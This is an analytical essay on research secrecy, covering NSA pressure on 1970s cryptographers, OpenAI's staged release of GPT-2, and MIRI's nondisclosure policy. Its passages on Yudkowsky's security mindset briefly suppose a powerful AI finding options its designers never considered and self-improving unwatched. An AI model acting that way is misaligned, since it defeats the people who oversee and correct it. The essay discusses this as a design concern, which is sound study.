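The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, was planning a symposium with several important papers on cryptography. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that presenting them could lead to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, then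 the agency's director, denied that it had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the warning concerned work on public-key cryptography by Stanford researchers, including Martin Hellman. In an ordinary cipher, two people must share a secret key beforehand. In a public-key system, each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and keeps a different key secret for decryption, so strangers can communicate privately. The IEEE went ahead with the symposium, and the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

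The government also used patent law. George Davida, an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent in October 1977. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. If he disobeyed, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, end date or appeal procedure. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After public protests, the government withdrew both orders in 1978.

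The next conflict was over funding for academic research. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which provided it, had agreed to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals, but would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. The NSA thought that publishing the results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that the two men discuss funding with the agency instead. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, compared the pressure on mathematicians with what had happened to physicists at Los Alamos. The NSF still funded both researchers. Adleman's grant required him to let the foundation review potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days before publication. Rivest's university, M.I.T., objected to that wording and negotiated its own. It already sent its cryptography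 results to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment.

The NSA argued for restraint because foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the agency could not easily break, notice weaknesses in the ciphers they already used, or learn something that endangered American codes. The last danger was greater because codes stayed in service so long. Some American equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing systems to last through 2030. Wallerstein also gives the opposing argument that too much secrecy about cryptography could harm national security, because businesses increasingly depended on electronic communications and would be exposed to fraud and sabotage without good encryption.

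The Public Cryptography Study Group, set up in 1980, looked for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly and explain any proposed cuts or delays as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but even after an appeal nobody had to comply. Davida, the only member to vote against the plan, feared that it would lead to compulsion and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge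 with a direct application.

By 1982 the system had handled about 46 papers. The NSA had concerns about two, and the parties settled both to everyone's satisfaction. It is unclear how many researchers took part, but the whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so participation must have been considerable for a scheme without penalties. The NSA still worried that a "blockbuster" discovery might reach print before anyone could stop it, because journals and the agency read manuscripts at the same time.

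The scheme does not seem to have settled the argument. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* argues that it failed and that Congress needed to legislate. Either way, academic cryptography continued outside the NSA, which began funding unclassified research in 1982. In 1994, the National Academy of Sciences named Hellman, whose work had prompted Meyer's warning, to a committee on national cryptography policy.

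### What carries over to AI

Fission researchers accepted secrecy, including some who found it repellent. This contradicts the strict version of the cultural claim, that open researchers will not accept secrecy. The case is consistent with a weaker version, that attachment to openness delays secrecy, since it probably contributed to the delay between Szilard's letter and Breit's committee. But that delay resulted from explicit decisions. Szilard asked for secrecy, Fermi and Joliot gave their reasons for objecting, and Pegram ruled on the question twice. Similar disputes in alignment organisations should have left letters or at least memories, though there might be neither if nobody raised the question.

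Cryptographers became security experts while publishing their research, so an open culture need not keep such people out of alignment research. If few cryptographers joined, their supposed need for secrecy is a poor explanation. Their example is much less informative about counter-intelligence officers, because breaking ciphers does not teach anyone to recognise a bribed colleague.

Both comparisons have limits, partly because the state played a larger role in the earlier fields. Groves could restrict travel and provide investigators, and the NSA understood cryptography well enough to judge individual papers. Wallerstein warned in 1982 that the voluntary review depended on this competence, on the field having only a few dozen researchers, and on dangerous papers being rare. In AI, companies do most of the work on the most capable models, and machine learning researchers post more preprints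 in an ordinary week than cryptographers then published in a year. Machine learning also has no equivalent of the *Physical Review*'s editor, through whom Szilard's friends could reach almost everyone working on fission in the country.

The physicists were also working during a war, and by June 1940 Lawrence could read about the danger in the newspapers. An enemy government employed capable physicists of its own. Alignment researchers have had to weigh less definite threats, including some from machines that did not yet exist. A voluntary restriction that seemed reasonable during the fall of France might not have attracted the same support in peacetime. Szilard had found less support for one a year earlier, before the war began.

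Perhaps the largest difference is that a trained model can be copied. A government that read the French article still needed uranium, graphite and factories before it could build a bomb. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, though running it takes computers. Kerckhoffs's principle is only partly useful here. A company that publishes its methods and guards its weights treats the weights much as a cipher's users treat a key. But users can replace a stolen key, making it useless for future messages, while training a new model does not disable a stolen copy of the old one. Algorithmic insights have no separate key, because the method is itself the secret.

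## Machine learning's publishing habit and the staged release of GPT-2

Machine learning researchers won open publication in a dispute with journal publishers over subscription fees, copyright and delay. That dispute gave them no reason to consider that an enemy might read their papers. When OpenAI announced in February 2019 that it was holding back the full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, researchers were used to publishing openly and had little experience of withholding their work.

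### How the field came to publish fast and free

In 2001 the field's leading journal was *Machine Learning*, owned by the Dutch publisher Kluwer. A university paid $1,050 a year for full access and an individual paid $120. A newspaper article from that November, reprinted on the website of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), reports that authors waited up to a year for their work to appear in print and that Kluwer did not allow them to post their articles on their personal web pages.

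Forty members of the editorial board resigned that year. Jordan (2001) circulated their reasons in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. Authors received none of the journal's revenue and felt entitled at least to the widest possible distribution of their work, but the fees cut them off from a much larger community of potential colleagues. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who later warned the public about the dangers of advanced AI.

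The board members who resigned supported JMLR, which Leslie Kaelbling of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had founded the year before. It was free to read, let authors keep copyright, promised reviews within six weeks and put final versions online at once. Kluwer (2001) replied that its own journal rejected more than 55 per cent of submissions and still published over 1,300 pages a year. Shai Ben-David, a board member who stayed, worried that an online journal with no page limit might accept too much. After the resignations, however, Kluwer dropped its rule about personal web pages.

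Preprints removed most of the remaining delay. By late 2018, Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described posting to arXiv before review as routine. ICLR, a conference that began in 2013, also made its reviewing public by posting submissions and referees' reports online. OpenAI's report on GPT-2 cites anonymous papers that were still under review at ICLR.

In 2018 researchers signed a pledge not to submit to, review for or edit *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature was preparing. They said it would be "a retrograde step", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018). About 3,000 people had signed by 15 May, most of them academic computer scientists, according to a *Science* report excerpted in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018).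 They also objected to journals that are free to read but charge authors. Most of them probably gave up little by signing, since the main machine learning conferences already charged nothing for reading or publishing papers.

Companies that wanted to hire machine learning researchers had to take their habit of publishing into account. Employers judge researchers largely by their public papers, so a company that forbids publication asks them to harm their job prospects, as Szilard had recognised in the case of young physicists in 1940. It is hard to say how much extra salary would have compensated them for not publishing. Publication also advertised the employer. OpenAI ended two of its posts about GPT-2 by telling interested readers that it was hiring.

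### What OpenAI held back, and for how long

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, said that OpenAI would publish most of its research for the time being. It also said that OpenAI expected to publish less in later years because of "safety and security concerns", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. That November, when MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that OpenAI was still in the early stages of acting on the Charter's clause on publishing less.

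OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could continue for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) estimated that on familiar topics such as Brexit, about half its samples were reasonable. At other times it repeated itself, changed the subject or described fires burning under water.

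OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords and the like). OpenAI conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work. It expected only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the matter.

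In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions of a model while watching for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the following timeline, in which the parameter counts for the smaller models differ slightly from those in the February announcement.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Released with it |
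|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | First version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Updated report; OpenAI also published a stronger detector |

Meanwhile OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the larger versions under a legal agreement. Partners could not share the model, and they reported on their research every four weeks. They had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. Adleman's cryptography grant had contained a similar clause, but the reviewer in that case was a government agency, while OpenAI was reviewing research on its own product.

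### Students and companies rebuild the model

OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that by August it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several of them withheld or restricted their models. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich, had announced that he would publish his replica, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He later co-founded Conjecture, the company with the written need-to-know policy. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that people could study the threat. The team at first gave the larger weights only to researchers who requested them. The company Hugging Face also decided against releasing a large model.

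In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a model much like the full GPT-2, partly to prove that a malicious person could do the same. By withholding the full model, OpenAI had delayed any danger from the publication of such a model by about six months.

Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI complain that they were largely unable to learn how close other groups were to replicating GPT-2, and that before February they had not known whether or how soon anyone else would publish a similar system. Researchers who post every finished paper usually say little about unfinished work. Szilard's circle, by contrast, had known which laboratories were measuring neutrons.

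### What the 2019 report found

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers by skill, from lowest to highest: curious or ideologically motivated people with few resources, programmers who could build a tool for spam, and well-funded groups such as those that work for states. OpenAI's staff watched online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2, but no code or campaign for doing so. The talk came mostly from people who did not understand the technology, and it had declined by mid-May.

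This is decent evidence about amateurs and very weak evidence about states, as Solaiman and colleagues recognise. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but OpenAI could not devote significant resources to such opponents. The monitoring also could not show whether people had no use for the largest model or just didn't have it. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the early talk. If so, the warning created the kind of attention hazard Bostrom had described, though apparently a minor one.

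Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism ran a more direct test. They trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it produced reasonably consistent propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not whether any group wanted to.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge the credibility of news articles that GPT-2 had continued from a real opening. The researchers picked the most readable samples for the test. Readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was about 75 per cent, statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles. An August summary had reported a wider gap in one group of readers, with 72 per cent finding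 GPT-2's articles credible and 83 per cent the *Times* articles.

Kreps and McCain then repeated the exercise without picking samples by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Many readers who noticed an error explained it away because the story sounded plausible. OpenAI took the small final gain of 0.19 points as a reason to release the full model. That gain may have been too reassuring, because the full model's advantage was mainly in its best outputs, which matter more than the average to a propagandist who reads 20 drafts and uses one.

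The simplest detector distinguished GPT-2's text from human text with 88 per cent accuracy for the smallest version of the model but only 74 per cent for the largest, where guessing would score 50. A stronger detector, which OpenAI built on another company's language model, reached about 95 per cent on the largest version. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9 per cent or more. If a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time on both kinds catches 9,500 machine posts and wrongly flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human. At 99.9 per cent, it catches 9,990 machine posts and wrongly flags 990 human ones.

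The Middlebury researchers found that even a much less sensitive detector could be useful. Grover missed most of the propaganda they had generated, but it almost never flagged human text as fake, so a moderator would have good reason to suspect an account even if Grover flagged only one or two per cent of its posts. Solaiman and colleagues expected platforms to keep relying heavily on other clues, such as how quickly an account posts.

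These figures are all from 2019. Language models have improved so much since then that the survey scores and detection rates do not show how well readers or software can spot generated text in 2026.

### The case against withholding, and OpenAI's answer

The day after the announcement, fast.ai, which teaches machine learning, published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). (A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker has had time to fix it.) Its writer argued for release because he thought that side had received little careful attention, but he did not claim to know the right answer. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, in the online AI magazine The Gradient, was blunter and described the episode as the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". The Gradient also ran a defence of OpenAI, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release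 Their Full Language Model*, which argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that researchers had to consider misuse before releasing a model.

Some critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Richard Socher, chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, at first objected that such models were not dangerous. Later, when his own team released one in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they made openness more important, because researchers needed the tools to build defences. It is difficult to tell from the 2019 evidence whether OpenAI had exaggerated. It found little misuse, but it had claimed only that misuse was possible and had said it was unsure of its decision.

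Withholding the weights, training code and data also made the results harder to check. OpenAI claimed records on several standard tests, including 63.24 per cent on one where the previous best was 59.23. Outsiders had to trust these figures or train a comparable model, which was practical mainly for people with a lot of computing power. That excluded most researchers without much money, the same people the field had tried to help when it fought over journal prices.

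Gokaslan and Cohen's replica supported the objection that OpenAI's delay achieved nothing. Gokaslan compared the delay with the disclosure of software flaws, where the wait is often about a month. The comparison is only partly helpful because OpenAI, though it borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure", had no maker to notify and no repair to wait for. The nearest equivalents to a repair were better detectors and a more suspicious public, and nobody could say when to expect either.

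OpenAI answered that it was testing a norm. From the start it had called the decision an experiment that might serve as a case study for a field that would eventually have to think about publication. The November release makes this easier to believe, because others had by then published larger language models, so holding back the 1.5-billion version protected very little, and OpenAI said it had kept to the schedule to give the community a complete test case. As a test of a norm, the experiment partly worked, since Grover's makers and others adopted similar caution, but it could not show that the delay had prevented any harm.

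### Arguments about when to publish

Two years before GPT-2, Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) treated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. Bostrom expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term, but he worried about a later race to build very advanced AI. A developer with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. If everyone publishes their methods, that lead may shrink to a few weeks, and the leader could then lose the race by taking any precaution that takes time. Bostrom was more favorable to openness about safety techniques because it doesn't have this drawback.

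By that reasoning, OpenAI withheld the less important part of GPT-2, the weights. A competitor in a race mainly wants the method, which OpenAI published in its paper. The weights mattered more to a spammer who could not train a model himself. Withholding them fit OpenAI's stated concern about misuse, but it means that the release was not a test of the argument about races.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) came out of a February 2017 workshop at Oxford for experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It advised AI researchers to learn from fields with longer experience of technology that can be used for both good and harm, such as computer security. It suggested they consider adopting that field's practice of employing friendly attackers to find weaknesses, and its procedures for disclosing flaws.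 It also proposed exploring risk assessments before publication, and licences that would give access to a system through a central provider. Three of the report's writers, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, were among those who signed the GPT-2 announcement a year later, and the staged release looks like an attempt to carry out their own advice.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought that people on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed from computer security too readily. They asked whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. In their view, the answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether defenders have a remedy, and how easily that remedy can spread.

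Software flaws do well on this test. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with the case of a computer security researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. Publishing was normal in his field, but locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. At the far extreme, a design for a uranium centrifuge helps someone build a bomb without helping anyone build a shelter.

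Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is more like a flaw in a physical lock than a flaw in software, because it is hard to fix. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no update will stop people from identifying each other by voice, which they do all the time and for good reasons. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing will reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it does in computer security. They don't consider the benefits of publishing beyond security, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth releasing.

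Their most useful idea for a laboratory may be that each part of a release helps different people. The biggest gains go to someone who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A state agency with its own AI researchers learns little from the GPT-2 paper that it could not work out for itself. A spam business with two programmers can read the paper but cannot afford the training, so it gains most from the weights. A teenager can do nothing with either, but could do some damage with a website that writes the text for him. Staged release of the weights is therefore aimed mainly at the spam business. Solaiman and colleagues similarly expected the process to affect the low and middle ranks of potential abusers.

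Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They want each researcher to ask what decision the whole field should adopt. This is a fair way to design a norm, but researchers will find it harder to follow before the norm exists. Joliot's group had published partly because they expected that someone else otherwise would, and Gokaslan and Cohen showed that OpenAI could not stop others from publishing either.

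Critics of the delay also appealed to the maxim that "security through obscurity" does not work, a descendant of Kerckhoffs's principle. That maxim is about systems that protect messages or machines, but the worry about GPT-2 was that someone might use it as a weapon. Keeping a weapon scarce can be worthwhile even if a determined enemy will eventually build one. Solaiman and colleagues accepted the maxim for the narrower reason that they had already described the model and released smaller versions, so a motivated person could rebuild the larger ones.

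### Which security experts took part

OpenAI consulted security experts. Solaiman and colleagues say they drew on "external engagement with security experts" and on discussions with policymakers in defence and intelligence. They do not say what the experts advised or whether any of it changed a decision. They thank Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known textbook on threat modelling, the practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Clark gave a talk at the Global Engagement Center, an American government office that countered foreign disinformation. The *Malicious Use* report had two writers from the security firm Endgame.

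OpenAI, a laboratory with a tradition of openness, sought out security specialists and found them willing to help, which counts against the idea that AI researchers and security specialists simply overlooked each other. Most of the specialists it named studied extremism, disinformation or attacks on software, and were used to publishing. This fits the cultural claim's prediction that security specialists who publish would arrive before intelligence officers. There is also a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI wanted to know how outsiders might misuse a model and so asked people who study misuse.

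A security expert would have asked how OpenAI was protecting the unreleased weights from theft. Solaiman and colleagues address this in one line, noting that each additional partner makes a premature release more likely, "accounting for hacks and leaks". They also mention that some partners used the larger models through a secure interface instead of receiving a copy. At four bytes per parameter, the full GPT-2 would take up about six gigabytes, and nothing in the staged release would have stopped an employee from carrying it out of the building on a cheap memory stick.

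OpenAI may have judged that this hardly mattered. It intended to release the model within months if the findings allowed, and several groups could already train their own, so a stolen copy would not have stayed useful for long. This supports the explanation that there was not yet much worth stealing. It also makes GPT-2 poor evidence of how OpenAI would behave with weights that nobody else could match.

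### Staged release after GPT-2

Withholding a model from the public keeps people from downloading it but does not prevent theft, and it makes a stolen copy more valuable because there are no free ones. In 2022, Stability AI let people use Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, on hosted computers and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. Stability AI had meant to publish them anyway, so it mainly lost time to observe how people used the model before the weights were public. A company that intended to keep its weights private could not have recovered from the same leak by changing its release schedule.

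*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that independent auditors examine a model during a staged release, and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Under OpenAI's arrangement, a partner who embarrassed the company might fear losing access to the next model. A board would remove that fear, but it would also give more people the weights, or at least a connection to them.

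Releasing one model in four sizes did not become the usual practice. By 2026 the large American developers mostly keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to them, sometimes to selected organisations first. OpenAI still holds that society should adapt in steps, but each step is now a more capable model. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* quotes its 2026 principles, which describe "our long-held strategy of iterative deployment". Selling access lets the company refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. It could do none of this to someone who had downloaded GPT-2, and it could do none of it to someone who stole the weights of a current model. The Charter's forecast about publishing has also come true, both at OpenAI and at other companies, including Google DeepMind, which has embargoed some of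 its papers.

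## LessWrong's public argument and MIRI's turn to nondisclosure

Three months before OpenAI held back GPT-2, the alignment nonprofit MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. MIRI had developed alongside LessWrong, a forum where people argued in public about nearly everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's leading researchers, had founded the forum in 2009.

LessWrong's founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays in which Yudkowsky taught probabilistic reasoning and described common errors of human judgement. The essays support arguing in public, because if people are bad at noticing their own mistakes, an argument becomes more trustworthy after strangers have attacked it. Anyone who had earned a few points of "karma" from other members' votes could publish a post without prior approval. This makes dangerous information awkward to handle, because a moderator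 may see a harmful post only after many people have read it.

### The post that Yudkowsky deleted

In July 2010 a member called Roko posted an argument about a future AI that would torture people who had imagined it but not helped create it. The Alignment Forum wiki article *Roko's Basilisk* reconstructs the reasoning with two characters: Alice, who is alive today, and Bob, an AI that someone may build later. Alice knows exactly how Bob works, including that he will reward her if she leaves him money and punish her if she doesn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, his threat can influence her now. Bob cannot threaten someone who has never thought about him, so hearing the argument would supposedly put a person in danger. The name "basilisk" comes from a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

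Roko meant this as an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. Other members mostly rejected the argument. Once Bob exists, punishing Alice uses resources and cannot change what she did. Yudkowsky also doubted that any human knew enough about a future AI to be in Alice's position.

Yudkowsky replied to Roko's post with a furious comment, partly in capital letters, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject. The ban lasted several years, usually given as five. He later wrote that he had never thought Roko's version of the argument was right, but had worried that some variant might work. He saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it, so removing it seemed to him the obvious thing to do. He admitted that yelling at Roko had been very foolish.

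Members argued publicly about the deletion too. One suggested that if a post raised the chance of an AI disaster by even a trillionth of a per cent, it was almost certainly not worth keeping. Another answered that nobody could estimate such a number, or even say whether the post raised or lowered the risk. That member also argued that deleting the post made the community look paranoid, which might hinder its work, and that without very strong reasoning the same excuse could justify almost anything. Some people who had read the post refused to pass it on. Another member announced he had copies of everything Yudkowsky had deleted.

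The ban drew attention to the argument. A few months later an anonymous editor described the affair on RationalWiki, an outside site, and inferred from the deletion that LessWrong's members believed Roko's argument. The members could not correct this on their own forum, so RationalWiki remained the main source for several years. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The Alignment Forum article concludes that anyone with a serious information hazard should be careful about suppressing it visibly, and repeats Bostrom's advice that it is often best not to respond at all. It also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single unusual incident.

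The incident shows how hard it is to withdraw something from a busy website. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same people could keep an unpublished result inside a small office. Yudkowsky was also trying to protect readers from an idea he thought nobody needed to know, rather than keep a secret from an adversary.

### "Security mindset" as Yudkowsky used it

By 2017 Yudkowsky was writing about security at length. He borrowed the phrase "security mindset" from the computer security writer Bruce Schneier. LessWrong's *Security Mindset* quotes Schneier as saying that good security professionals can't walk into a shop without noticing how they might shoplift. When Schneier heard about a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership, he thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

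Yudkowsky called imagining attacks "ordinary paranoia" and thought it was the easier half of the skill. He explained the other half in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a philanthropist and a computer security professional. If a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file, an ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines a thief reading it and hides the file in a special part of the disk. He may then encrypt the file, but the computer needs the key to check a password, so he must hide the key too. Even if he hides seven keys in seven places, a thief who can read the disk directly may get them all at once.

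Someone with the security mindset looks for a way to avoid storing the passwords. The computer can keep a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the file still can't log in with its contents. The programmer should protect the file as well, in case the hash has a flaw, but security no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the disk. Kerckhoffs had reasoned similarly when he required a cipher to remain secure after the enemy captured the machine.

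The dialogue also explains why testing is not enough. An input of one kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2<sup>8000</sup> possible inputs, or about 10<sup>2400</sup>. If 10<sup>100</sup> of them make the program misbehave, the chance that a random input does so is about 1 in 10<sup>2300</sup>. The program could run on random inputs until the end of the universe without failing, while an intelligent attacker who understands it might find a bad input in an afternoon. Yudkowsky's argument applies to anything that searches for bad inputs, whether or not it is a human enemy. He feared that a powerful AI could search its own options in the same way and find one that its designers had never considered.

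Yudkowsky therefore wanted designs that stay safe even when their designers have guessed wrong. In one discussion of an AI that might improve itself overnight while nobody was watching, the other person thought such fast improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that the designer shouldn't have to guess the speed, and that the system should measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer approves what it has done.

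Much professional security work starts from a different premise. *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling*, a page from a college course that assigns Yudkowsky's essay, tells students that perfect security does not exist, so security is about analysing risk. A company asks who might attack, what the attack would cost, and how much it is worth spending to prevent it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, gave the example of large firms that lose some money to fraud every year but decline the elaborate precautions their security experts would like, because the losses are a tiny fraction of their costs. A hundredfold increase in fraud might bankrupt them, but they consider that unlikely. This approach suits losses that a firm can survive and learn from, whereas Yudkowsky was worried about a first failure that nobody would survive.

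His essay is also about designing a machine rather than guarding an organisation. Hashing lets a computer check a password without storing it, but researchers have to know an insight to use it. To protect an insight, a laboratory therefore has to rely on compartments, vetting and watching for people who talk too much, all of which depend on fallible assumptions about people. Members of the community could discuss "security mindset" for years without discussing how to stop a spy, so their frequent use of the phrase is poor evidence that their information security was adequate.

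### "Six Dimensions" and the spies it had in mind

In November 2017 Yudkowsky also wrote a private document that does discuss spies. An AI researcher had asked him what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what human minds can do) would need. MIRI staff released his answer, lightly edited, on 30 May 2022. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists trustworthy command, closure of research, operational security, commitment to the common good, an "alignment mindset" and sufficient resources. It describes several levels of performance on each, and the levels for the two dimensions that concern secrecy are as follows.

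| Level | Closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Researchers can decline to publish, at moderate personal cost | Random people cannot wander through the building |
| Improving | A group inside the project keeps its work to itself, with the leaders' approval | A little brother could not steal the work; the project uses encryption, and the closed group signs nondisclosure agreements |
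| Adequate | Everyone agrees with closure, and information goes only to people who need it | Major governments cannot steal the work unnoticed without unusual effort; all members pass screening like that for a security clearance; the code runs on isolated servers with cleared guards in the room |
| Excellent | None given | Military or national-security grade |

"Adequate" security corresponds roughly to RAND's later ISL4. Yudkowsky named Russian intelligence as an example of a thief. He expected that even a good project would have an AGI for at least a year before it could safely use it for the one task that mattered, preventing others from building a dangerous one. During that year, anyone who stole the code could remove its safety measures and run it at full power. Stolen ideas could be nearly as bad, because a rival might need only a tenth of the labour to build a dangerous system from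 them. He also warned that a project with strict secrecy would lose its advantage by merging with a less secretive one, because the combined building would contain unscreened people.

The document shows that by 2017 Yudkowsky, one of the community's central figures, thought a hypothetical AGI project should have need-to-know rules, screening and isolated servers. It was not a plan for MIRI's own office. He also wanted to recruit "brilliant young computer security researchers", not to secure the project but because he hoped that some of them could do the deep reasoning that alignment requires. He wasn't sure this would work, but wanted to see someone try.

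Yudkowsky was much warier of the state. He doubted that anyone could obtain military-grade security without doing more harm than good, because an organization able to provide it would be hard to trust with control of an AGI. This reason for keeping some distance from intelligence agencies has little to do with support for open publication. In fact, he blamed an "openness fad" for damaging an earlier attempt by the head of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to keep a technical lead.

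The document stayed unpublished for four and a half years. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the comments that staff had long wanted to release it but had repeatedly failed to produce a revised version they liked. Some readers looked for gaps in the document, as LessWrong readers usually do. One pointed out that even a project with excellent security could lose its knowledge when a researcher left for a competitor.

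### What MIRI decided in November 2018

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Most results would stay internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI had already tried to make sure that logical induction, its theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, was not dangerous before publishing it. Under the new policy, results stayed private by default even if nobody could say what was dangerous about them.

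The policy mainly concerned research that MIRI had started in 2017. Soares called its aim "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a good student can now handle. MIRI's researchers were writing software to test ideas about optimization, the search for a solution that scores well. They hoped to find a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, which developers use to train nearly all modern AI models by making many small corrections.

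One reason for keeping this private was speed. Soares believed that AGI could cause a catastrophe and that time was short, so he wanted researchers to make progress instead of writing explanations and defending their intuitions to a wide audience. This motive extends beyond MIRI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, on why someone who expects AGI within two years might feel they have no time to write papers.

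Soares also thought that outsiders would gain little from the ideas at this stage. He compared them to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which described electromagnetism in hundreds of pages before James Clerk Maxwell reduced it to a few equations. In his view, practical scientists could wait for the equations. Machine learning researchers were not using logical induction, and people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

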